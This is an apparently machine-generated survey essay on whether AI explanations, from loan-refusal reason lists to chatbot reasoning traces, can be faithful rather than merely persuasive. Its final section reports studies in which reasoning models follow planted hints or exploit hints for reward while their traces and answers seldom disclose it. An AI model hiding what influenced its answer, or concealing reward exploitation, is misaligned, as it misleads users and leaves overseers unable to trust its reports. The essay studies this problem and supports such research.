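# Whether AI explanations shown to users can support trust and accountability without misleading them

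## What explanation displays are and what they are asked to do

An explanation display is the part of an interface that shows a user why an artificial intelligence (AI) system gave a particular output. A bank may list the factors behind a refused loan, an online platform may note why an advertisement appeared, and a chatbot may summarise its reasoning. The people who build and regulate these systems hope that such displays will help users trust a system when it deserves trust, and make the organisation running it answer for what it does. Explainable AI, the research field that supplies the methods, grew quickly after 2016. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, trace the growth to two events of that year. The US defence research agency DARPA set up a programme on the subject, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which pushed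 companies to explain automated decisions.

Suppose a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default, and the estimate is above the lender's limit. The lender's website turns her down and lists three reasons: a recent late payment, heavy use of her existing credit, and several recent applications for credit elsewhere. Four steps lead from the model to what she does next, and each can go wrong in a different way. The system produces an output, a method produces an explanation of that output, an interface presents the explanation, and a person acts on it.

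### From the refusal to the applicant's next move

The output may be wrong, and an accurate list of the reasons for it does not correct the error. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a population of borrowers whose true default risk they knew, and trained a credit model on it. The model separated defaulters from the rest of the population almost as well as the true risk did. Its estimates for individuals were less exact, and its errors were larger among the applicants it refused than among applicants in general.

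An accurate explanation may at least expose a faulty model. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) describes a display that highlights the part of a medical image on which a cancer diagnosis rests. The highlight correctly shows that the model relied on the hospital's name, so a doctor can see at a glance that the model is faulty. The loan applicant would find it harder to spot a fault, because "recent late payment" is a sensible reason to refuse a loan and would not show her that the model has overestimated her risk.

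The second step is the method for finding the reasons. Lenders' newer models are often too complex for anyone to read the reasons off them directly, so a separate procedure works them out afterwards, producing a post-hoc explanation. One widely used procedure, baseline Shapley attribution, divides the gap between the refused applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the factors. It switches the factors from the approved applicant's values to the refused applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in score that each factor makes.

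The reasons given for a refusal depend heavily on which approved applicants are used for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov ranked the reasons for each simulated refusal twice, first against a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed and then against the people who had narrowly passed and most resembled the refused applicant. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of refusals, although the model and the applicants' records stayed the same. Replacing the model's scores with the true risk, while keeping the comparison group fixed, changed the leading reason for only about 7 percent. In one case, the applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of the available credit limit. Against the broad sample, the overdue account explained the entire gap and credit use explained none of it. Against people who had also fallen behind on payments, credit use became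 the largest factor. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was so large, so it is not typical. Both rankings are correct, but they use different comparisons, and an applicant cannot tell from a three-line list of reasons which comparison was used.

Factors that matter only in combination cause a further problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example based on US refusal notices, which must give the "principal reasons" for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 units to the risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 units each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet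 correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the score by the full 4 units, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by what each would change alone also fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any weight.

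At the third step, the interface shortens the explanation and puts it into words. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that a language model wrote from a feature attribution. The letter reports a 70 percent risk against a limit of 25 percent, names the 48-month term as the strongest factor, and suggests asking for a smaller sum. It passes all the paper's accuracy checks, which cover the values, the direction and ranking of the factors, and the predicted probability, but not the advice. The size of the loan was a secondary factor in this decision, so an applicant who reapplied for less might be refused again.

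The wording of an explanation can also hide facts. In one prompt, *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) instructs a language model to redo a loan decision it first got wrong and to write to the applicant as if this were the initial evaluation. This research prompt is not evidence of what banks do. Still, an applicant who received such a letter would not learn that the system had already made a mistake on her file, which is probably the fact she would most want if she appealed.

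Finally, the applicant might pay down a credit card and reapply, ask for her file, complain, or give up. A list of reasons can look like a list of things to fix, but sometimes there is nothing she can fix. In an example from *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), the bank tells a customer that, because she is 57, it would have refused her even a far smaller loan. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations can make people think they have control over a decision when they have little, and that others may then hold them responsible for the result.

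### The main kinds of display

Lenders' reason lists are one form among several. The samples below are illustrations.

| Kind of display | What it gives the reader | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Each factor's share of the responsibility for the output | "Late payment 50%, credit use 30%, recent applications 20%" |
| Counterfactual | A change in the input that would have changed the output | "Had you used under 30% of your credit limit, we would have approved the loan" |
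| Highlighted image regions | The parts of a picture that weighed most | A scan with a coloured patch over one lung |
| Written rationale | Reasons in ordinary sentences | "You asked for a much longer term than most approved applicants" |
| Reasoning trace or summary | The text that a language model generates before its answer, whole or shortened | "Compared income with debts, then checked the lending rules" |
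| Source links | Documents offered as support for a statement | "See the lender's fee schedule, page 4" |
| Confidence figure | A number for how sure the system is | "Likelihood that this answer is correct: 85%" |

These displays convey different information, and readers can easily confuse them. The 70 percent in the refusal letter is the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant will default, but a reader could mistake it for the model's certainty about its own decision. A counterfactual describes an application that she did not make, and it need not show how much any factor weighed in the one she did make. The "even if" statement about the 57-year-old customer is related to the counterfactual, but it describes a change that would have made no difference.

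In reasoning traces and many written rationales, the system that gave the answer also writes the explanation, which Afroogh and colleagues call self-explanation. Such text reads like a first-hand report, but its fluency is not evidence that it is one.

### Trust and reliance

Whether a display helps or harms trust depends on what trust means. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapts a definition from the sociology of trust between people. In this sense, trusting an AI system means believing that it will keep to some "contract" and accepting the risk of loss if it does not. The contract is any expectation at issue, such as that a lending model predicts defaults correctly or does not discriminate by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping to it, so people can trust an untrustworthy system or fail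 to trust a trustworthy one.

Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this with a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both better models and better interfaces, so a polished interface often accompanies a good model. But if a user trusts the system because of its interface, she would trust it just as much with a worse model, so her trust is unwarranted even when the model is good. The example suggests testing for warranted trust by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring again. The amount by which trust changes indicates how much of it was warranted. A lender could try this by putting a deliberately weakened model behind its refusal page. If readers found the decisions just as credible as before, their trust would have come from the page rather than the model. Jacovi and colleagues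 concede that methods for this kind of evaluation are underdeveloped.

In Jacovi and colleagues' account, explanations can still be useful. They imagine a model that is right only half the time overall, but more often for some groups of applicants than for others. An explanation that reveals this pattern doesn't change the model's accuracy, but it lets a loan officer anticipate when the model will be right. The officer may also learn to distrust the model in other cases, which they count as a success as long as the model's real weakness causes the distrust.

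*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) defines reliance as behaviour that follows from a system's advice, and treats trust as an attitude, which researchers have to measure with questionnaires. (Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" differently, for dependence on things to which nobody attributes intentions, such as a stool.) The paper cites an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task also influence whether people follow advice. A 2023 survey, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, likewise finds discrepancies across multiple studies between what people report and what they do. A finding that an explanation raised "trust" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers measured attitude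 or behaviour.

Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Both terms fit the loan officer better than the applicant, who cannot reject a refusal. She relies instead on the explanation, when she takes the three reasons as true and plans her finances around them.

### Accountability

According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), work on algorithms typically adopts Bovens's definition of accountability, which comes from public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body to which the actor must answer. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

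For Bovens, publishing information is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise it. A monologue to which no one can reply is not enough either. He also requires that consequences be possible, though the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still be very effective in securing redress.

In the loan example, the actor is the lender, and the forum might be a regulator, a court or an ombudsman. The applicant can question the lender but can seldom impose consequences on it, so accountability depends largely on whether she can take her case to someone who can. The three reasons on her screen supply part of the first element, the explanation. She can't tell from them whether the lender's conduct was justified, because they don't mention the model, the limit or the comparison group, all of which the lender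 chose. Lima and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can even make the algorithm look like the party that acted for reasons, and so shift blame away from the people who built it.

### Why the two aims can pull apart

An explanation display may be meant to win trust, so that the reader accepts a decision, or to support accountability by equipping the reader to object to it. A display meant to win trust works better if it is short, coherent and encouraging. To object to a lender's decision, however, the reader needs the figures the lender used, the comparison it made, any earlier decision on the file, and the name of someone who can overturn the result. Much of this information would make the reader less comfortable.

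Gilpin and colleagues illustrate the tension, perhaps unintentionally, when they set out how closely an explanation should match the underlying model for each audience. They call for a close match for regulators, who need to establish responsibility, and a loose one for people affected by a decision, whose explanations are meant to build confidence. They also warn that a system can become trusted without being trustworthy, and call this a new "dark pattern", the designers' term for an interface that tricks users into acting against their own goals. Allowing a loose match for affected people seems to invite this kind of misplaced trust.

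The conflict seems to disappear if the aim is warranted trust, since an applicant who can check the lender's figures has better grounds both for accepting a sound refusal and for contesting a bad one. But that aim requires a provider to welcome warranted distrust of its own product, and the field has mostly not set its goals that way. Afroogh and colleagues note that the DARPA programme named user trust as its central objective. US refusal notices have had different purposes from the start. Shanklin and colleagues find two in the history of the law, neither of which requires the applicant to be satisfied: to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds, and to let consumers correct errors or improve their applications.

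### When a display misleads

An explanation display misleads when it leaves readers with a false belief about how the output arose, how reliable it is, or what they can do about it, even if nobody intended to mislead them. Requiring intent would excuse most of the failures above, since the Shapley method splits joint effects for good mathematical reasons and the writer of a refusal letter may want to help. The definition is broad, and some people will misread any text, so it is most useful when applied to what a display's ordinary readers come to believe, which researchers can measure.

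An explanation can be faithful, plausible or persuasive, and these properties vary independently. A faithful explanation correctly describes what produced the output, though researchers have several tests for this, which can give conflicting results. A plausible explanation makes sense to the reader. A persuasive explanation makes the reader more likely to accept the output. Even a faithful explanation can leave the reader with a false belief. The two-reason notice in Shanklin and colleagues' example lists factors that really did count against the applicant, but she could still wrongly conclude from it that her credit-use figure was not worth checking.

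## The difference between an accurate explanation and a persuasive one

A lender drafting a refusal notice can check the draft against what the model did, or ask applicants what they think of it. The two checks can favour different drafts. Researchers who build explanation methods have often relied on asking people, and since 2016 several critics have argued that this rewards persuasiveness rather than accuracy.

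### How the distinction arose

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave an early warning about post-hoc explanations "optimized to placate subjective demands". A designer who keeps adjusting an explanation method until people like the results may end up, deliberately or not, with one that produces misleading but plausible explanations. Lipton adds that people already give such explanations, and that journalists and social scientists have shown that college admissions decisions credited to "leadership" or "originality" often hide racial or gender discrimination.

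*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes between descriptive and persuasive explanation strategies. A descriptive strategy takes a given form of explanation, such as a decision tree, and finds the version that most closely matches the underlying model. A persuasive strategy accepts a looser match to suit readers' knowledge, preferences or expectations. Herman links description to transparency, and persuasion to trust and understanding. "Persuasive" is used broadly here, covering both shortening an explanation so that people can follow it and trying to get them to agree with the output.

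*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) did much to popularize the terms "faithful" and "plausible." Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many papers confuse the two or never state which one they measure. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the explanation's faithfulness has legal consequences.

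*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that people explain things to teach, to check someone else's understanding, to assign blame or to persuade, and it treats plausibility as an aim of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. It concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. That seems right when the aim is to win agreement, but it is less convincing when the aim is clarity, since people learn nothing from an explanation they can't follow.

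### Four combinations

An explanation can be both faithful and plausible. Lipton notes that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, reported in 2011 that it trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression adds up weighted factors. If the factors that contribute most to the sum include late payments and heavy debt, a notice listing them describes the calculation correctly and makes sense to the applicant.

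An accurate explanation can also look wrong. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A doctor who read "asthma lowered the estimated risk" might think the explanation was broken, even though it described the model accurately. The explanation would also help a hospital see that using the model to decide who needed urgent care would leave asthma patients with too little.

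Plausible but unfaithful explanations are easy to produce. In one system that Lipton discusses, one model chooses actions and a second model writes explanations for them. The designers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. That training did not reward it for accurately describing how the first model chose, so its explanations may sound like a thoughtful player's but misdescribe how the actions were chosen.

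Jacovi and Goldberg invent an example of an explanation that is neither faithful nor plausible. A system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to its answer, but when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks, which at least give the reader a reason to be suspicious. When the answer is right, it highlights random content words, which look more sensible but are equally unfaithful.

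### Why readers' ratings cannot reveal an unfaithful explanation

Suppose a lender has two models. One refuses applicants mainly for late payments and the other mainly for their postcode, but the notice gives "recent late payment" as the reason in both cases. The notice is faithful only to the first model. Applicants can't see how either model decides, so they would presumably rate the notice the same in both cases, and their ratings wouldn't measure whether it is faithful.

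Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. This is slightly too strong, because a reader can sometimes tell that something has gone wrong. An applicant who has never paid late knows that a notice citing a late payment is false about her. But she can't tell from the notice whether it misstates the reason for the decision or accurately describes a decision based on a late payment wrongly recorded in the lender's file.

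Measuring how well people perform with an explanation also fails to show whether it is accurate. In the invented highlighting system, users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking words highlighted and to doubt those with punctuation highlighted. Their accuracy would improve, though every highlight was random. Comparing an explanation with the reasons human experts would give has a similar flaw, since it measures whether the model appears to reason as people think it should. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of evaluation methods, accordingly classifies human annotation, user satisfaction and user trust under "persuasibility".

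Herman worries that a whole field relying on such scores can become biased without anyone intending it. People trust models more and understand them better when the models match their expectations. If those expectations are mistaken, an explanation method can score higher by fitting them more closely and describing the model less accurately. Journals then favour the highest-scoring methods and other researchers copy them, which adds to the bias.

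Some evidence suggests that plausibility and faithfulness go together in explanations written by language models. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation on two tasks, using another language model to score plausibility, but presents the result with caution because the sample was small. Even a solid correlation would not help a reader judge a single explanation, because the unfaithful explanations that matter most also read well.

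### Removing the named factors

Researchers therefore test whether an explanation is faithful by checking it against the model's behavior. For feature attributions, one approach is to remove the features ranked highest and see whether the output changes.

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 40 percent, and her notice lists late payments and credit use as reasons. A tester replaces those two figures with typical values for approved applicants and runs the model again. If the estimate falls to 18 percent, the two factors mattered. The tester then restores them, replaces everything else with typical values, and reruns the model. If the estimate is 37 percent, the two factors are almost enough to produce the original result by themselves. Researchers call the first measure, here a change of 22 points, comprehensiveness, and the second, here a change of 3 points, sufficiency.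 For a good explanation, the first change should be large and the second small.

Removing a factor is difficult because a credit model needs a value in every field, so the tester has to supply one, and the choice affects the result. The altered record may also describe an applicant unlike any in the model's training data. A test called Remove and Retrain deals with this by retraining the model without the top-ranked factors. But Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that people who need post-hoc explanations often have no access to the underlying model. The retrained model is also, strictly speaking, a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

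Removal tests also assume that each factor contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. So if either of two faults would trigger a penalty, an explanation that correctly names one of them will fail the test. Other researchers look instead at stability, meaning that two nearly identical inputs with the same output should have nearly identical explanations. Lipton notes that highlighted image regions can change greatly when a single pixel moves.

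None of these tests observes the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes them as proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and calls validating faithfulness an open problem. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites evidence that the faithfulness of feature attributions depends on the task and the model. A method that passes these tests on one lender's model may therefore fail them on another's.

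### Fidelity and what an average hides

Some explanations are themselves small models. A lender might train a short list of rules to imitate its complex model, then use those rules to explain the model's decisions. This stand-in also makes decisions, so anyone with access to both can compare their outputs. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) defines fidelity as the average of a score L(B(x), E(x)) over all cases x, where B is the original model and E is the stand-in. In the simplest version, L is 1 when the two give the same decision and 0 when they differ, so fidelity is the share of cases in which they agree.

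Suppose a stand-in rule agrees with a lender's model on 950 of 1,000 applicants, and 50 of the applicants live in one postcode.

| Applicants | Number | Stand-in agrees with the model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the postcode | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| From everywhere else | 950 | 920 | 96.8% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The lender could truthfully advertise that the stand-in matches the model's decision in 95 percent of cases. But for two in five people from the postcode, the stand-in reaches the opposite decision, so its rules cannot be the reason for the model's decisions about them.

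The errors could also hide discrimination. Suppose the model approves 60 percent of applicants elsewhere but only 10 of the 50 from the postcode. The stand-in approves the same 10 and another 20 whom the model refused. Its errors elsewhere cancel out, so it approves 60 percent of both groups. An auditor who examined only the stand-in would find no difference between the groups, even though the model's approval rates differ by 40 percentage points. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, a stand-in's gap in approval rates differs from the model's gap by exactly the difference in the stand-in's average error between the groups.

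The gaps they measured on real data were less severe than the one in this invented case. They tested four explanation methods and two types of model on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. Fidelity differed by up to 7 percent between groups, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21 percent below the average. Retraining the stand-ins to give the groups more equal weight narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

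Even if a stand-in model has high fidelity for everyone, it may reach its predictions for different reasons than the original model. If low incomes are common in a postcode, for example, the original might refuse people because of their postcode while the stand-in refuses nearly the same people because of their income. Treating fidelity as a measure of faithfulness assumes that models which make the same predictions use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg cite work in which models built to mimic an original model's decisions yielded different explanations.

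### Several reasons for one decision

Different explanation methods can give conflicting reasons for the same result, even when the model is simple enough to write on one line. Suppose a risk score is 10 points for each late payment plus half a point for each percent of the credit limit in use. An applicant with two late payments who uses 80 percent of her limit scores 20 plus 40, or 60. A gradient method measures how much the score would change if each factor rose slightly. It ranks late payments first, because one more adds 10 points, while one more percent of credit use adds half a point. Another method, Gradient\*Input, multiplies each of those rates by the applicant's own figure. It ranks credit use first, because credit use supplied 40 of her 60 points. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how sensitive the score is to each factor, and the second measures how much each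 factor contributed to it.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods at US technology and financial firms to learn how often this happens in practice. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientist would have trusted the prediction with the first explanation but not with the second. So confidence in the model depended on which method someone happened to run, and apparently on which result looked more sensible.

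The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. One neural network was trained to predict whether COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, would rate a defendant as high or low risk. For this network, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the factors in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The simple gradient and Gradient\*Input consistently disagreed on the defendants' data. Disagreement was generally stronger on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants, perhaps because those records had 20 factors and the defendants' had seven. But LIME and KernelSHAP, two widely used methods, gave closely matching results when ranking patches of an image.

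Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Agreement would make practitioners' decisions easier, but methods that agree can still share the same error.

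A single "main reason" therefore exists only once someone has chosen which change to consider, what to compare it with, and how to measure it. The model does not settle these choices, so a provider can make the ones that give the most flattering answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points to a deeper obstacle, the "Rashomon problem", and argues that even faithful post-hoc explanations can be arbitrary. In machine learning, the name usually means that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. A lender with a different but equally accurate model might have refused the same woman for other reasons, and a faithful notice would have given those reasons instead.

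Some reasons are still better than others. If the model never used her age, a notice that gives her age as a reason is wrong, whichever question the explanation method answers.

### When simplifying becomes misleading

Defenders of imperfect explanations argue, with good reason, that every useful explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg agree. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information by definition, and for some inputs it must depart from that reasoning. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and consider it unproductive to keep refuting methods with single counterexamples. They would rather treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of cases.

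Grading explanations helps only if someone knows which ones have lost accuracy. Herman describes researchers who fit a decision tree 40 levels deep to a model and then cut it to 10 levels so that people can read it. The shortened tree may still reach the same decision for many loan applicants, but if the deciding question was at level 23, it gives a reason that did not settle the applicant's case. Herman recommends first matching the model closely, then shortening the explanation as a separate step. A lender can then compare the two versions and see whose explanations have become less accurate.

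A simplification misleads when the missing part would change what the reader believes about the decision or does next. Leaving out 27 of 30 factors is harmless if together they barely moved the score, but leaving out even one is serious if correcting it would have reversed the refusal. Wording also matters, because a reader who knows that the list is partial can ask for the rest, while "the reasons for our decision" implies that the list is complete. An error rate that is tolerable when the errors affect applicants at random is harder to defend when they mostly affect applicants from one postcode.

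The reason for omitting a factor can also be a warning sign that an explanation is persuasive rather than accurate. A lender that omits a factor because it had little effect is simplifying the notice for the reader. But if the lender omits the postcode because applicants object to its use, they will probably rate the shorter notice more highly precisely because it is less faithful to how the decision was made.

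### Wrong reasons for right answers

Two experiments tested whether a wrong explanation is harmless when the system's answer is correct. Both used explanations whose content was wrong or irrelevant. Neither checked whether the explanations matched the system's own reasoning, so they show the effects of plausible falsehoods but are only indirect evidence about unfaithful explanations.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot that suggested answers. The chatbot gave the right answer to 13 puzzles, with a correct explanation for seven and an irrelevant one for six. For example, in one puzzle the word "flowers" was the odd one out because the other words were all names of flowers, but the explanation said they were colours. Students were significantly less accurate when a correct answer came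 with a misleading explanation. A score from the well-explained puzzles would be higher than one from the badly explained puzzles about 79 percent of the time. Students' confidence did not differ significantly, though with so few students the study could have missed a modest difference.

Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect", in which a bad explanation makes people wary of good advice. They also read the confidence result as a sign that students did not notice the bad explanations. These two interpretations are hard to reconcile. The chatbot's answer was right, so students who made a mistake must have chosen a different one, and it is unclear why they would do so if the explanation had not troubled them. The good and bad explanations also accompanied different puzzles, although the puzzles with bad explanations were, if anything, easier. The researchers describe the study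 as exploratory.

The larger experiment, reported in *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), tested what people retain after the help has gone. In it, 160 people sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. In the main round, one group of 40 worked alone, and three other groups of 40 received correct answers from the language model GPT-4o. One of these three groups got no explanation, one got a correct explanation, and one got an explanation that described features of a different style. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings unaided and described each style in their own words.

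| Group | Correct with help available | Correct afterwards, unaided | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Correct answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct answers, correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Correct answers, wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The abstract reports that wrong explanations impaired people's reasoning as well as their ability to do the task, but the results are weaker than that. While help was available, people with wrong explanations did significantly worse than those with correct ones. They also scored lower in the unaided round, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the main prediction about later performance failed. The clearest lasting harm was in the descriptions, where people who had read wrong explanations scored significantly lower than people who had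 seen only the answers, but not significantly lower than those who had correct explanations or no help.

Correct explanations did not raise the description score above that of the answers alone. Readers also showed little sign of telling good explanations from bad, as the two groups' average trust in the system differed by less than two points on a 100-point scale. Spitzer and colleagues compare the participants with wrong explanations to people who make the right decisions for the wrong reasons. An applicant who was rightly refused a loan could be in the same position if her notice named the wrong factors, and she would then go into her next application with a mistaken idea of what lenders look for.

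## Whether a chatbot's reasoning and sources show how it reached its answer

Suppose the refused applicant asks a chatbot whether to move her credit-card debt into a single new loan, and mentions that her brother, who works at a bank, thinks she should. The chatbot displays a grey line reading "Comparing interest costs", then answers yes and gives two links to pages about debt. When she asks why, it writes a paragraph about interest rates. None of this mentions her brother. If the chatbot would have answered no had she not mentioned his opinion, it has repeated that opinion and added arguments for it.

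The screen mixes different kinds of text, which she could easily read as one record of how the chatbot reached its answer. The grey line summarizes a reasoning trace, and a different model may have written that summary. The chatbot's model generated the trace before the answer and then used it as input when producing the answer. The paragraph about interest rates is a justification that the model wrote after the answer. The links lead to other people's pages, which may support the answer whether or not the model used them.

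### What the main chatbots display

Users of the best-known chatbots mostly see summaries of the model's reasoning. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the raw reasoning trace and show what "seems like a summarized version" of it. Outsiders can't confirm this because they can't see the trace. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which anyone can download and run, add a commentary for the user that is separate from the reasoning text they generate before answering. Palod and colleagues think the model may well write this commentary after the fact.

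The Chinese company DeepSeek gives access to the full trace of its R1 model, so Palod and colleagues used R1 to study how traces, summaries of traces and arguments for the answer each affect readers' trust. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini summarised the traces and another DeepSeek model, V3, wrote the arguments, so neither came from the model that had produced the answer. Companies may produce their summaries differently, but any summary can omit information that was in the trace, in addition to whatever the trace itself left out. If traces mentioned a decisive influence 70 percent of the time, and summaries kept half of those mentions, people reading the summaries would learn of the influence in only 35 percent of cases.

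### How the cue test works

Readers often fail to notice what a chatbot's written reasoning leaves out. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), people reported an error in only 39.4 percent of reasoning chains with a missing step. Researchers therefore plant an influence themselves and check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023). Turpin's team added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

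In Young's version, the tester first asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say C. The tester then picks one of the wrong options, say B, adds a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, and asks again. If the new answer is not B, the tester discards the case. If the model switches to B, the tester assumes the hint caused the switch and checks whether the trace acknowledges the hint. The score is the share of switched cases in which the trace acknowledges the hint.

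Suppose a model answers 500 questions, switches to the hinted answer on 120, and acknowledges the hint in 84 of those traces, for a score of 70 percent. The other 380 questions don't count, so the score does not measure how often hints change the model's answers. A model that rarely follows hints but never mentions them would score lower than one that follows them constantly and mentions half of them, though the first might mislead fewer people.

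The test is also valid only if the hint caused the switch. A model whose answer was unstable might have switched to B anyway. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, and hinting at a wrong answer. It also asks open-ended questions, because a model with four options to choose from can pick the hinted one by chance.

### What traces leave out

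The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025). According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues also found that when training led models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

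*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75 percent of the time. The model followed wrong hints more often as training went on, but its written reasoning seldom mentioned them. Following the hints was a good way to earn reward, and this kind of training gives a model no obvious incentive to disclose that it did so.

Young tested DeepSeek-R1 again, along with 11 other open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to run. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A Claude model judged that 69.7 percent of the traces acknowledged the hint. Young also searched the traces for telltale phrases and sent the unclear cases to a panel of three other language models, which gave a figure of 82.6 percent. The table shows both results for half of the models.

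| Model | Acknowledged the hint, by the Claude judge | By phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one method and first by the other. A likely reason is that the phrase search counts any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge is instructed to check whether the reasoning depends on the hint. A trace that notes the professor's view, claims to check it independently and then adopts it would pass the phrase search but might fail the Claude judge's check. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate.

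DeepSeek-R1's score of 74.8 percent is also nearly double the one Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and that DeepSeek's model may have changed between the studies. The higher 2026 scores therefore don't prove that traces now reveal more of what influenced an answer. In both studies, traces often omitted something that changed the answer.

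The acknowledgement rate also varied with the content of the hint. With Claude as the judge, traces acknowledged 79.4 percent of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9 percent of those from a professor, and 35.5 percent of those telling the model that it had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. This is a problem for the applicant, because people ordinarily bring opinions and earlier conversations to a chatbot. But the phrase search put acknowledgement of the professor at 97.3 percent, so the ranking is also uncertain.

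### What reaches the reader

Someone who reads only the final answer learns much less than someone who reads the trace. Using keywords alone, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorted 10,506 hint-influenced cases in the same way. Only the trace referred to the hint in 55.4 percent of cases, both the trace and the answer did in 32.4 percent, and neither did in 11.8 percent.

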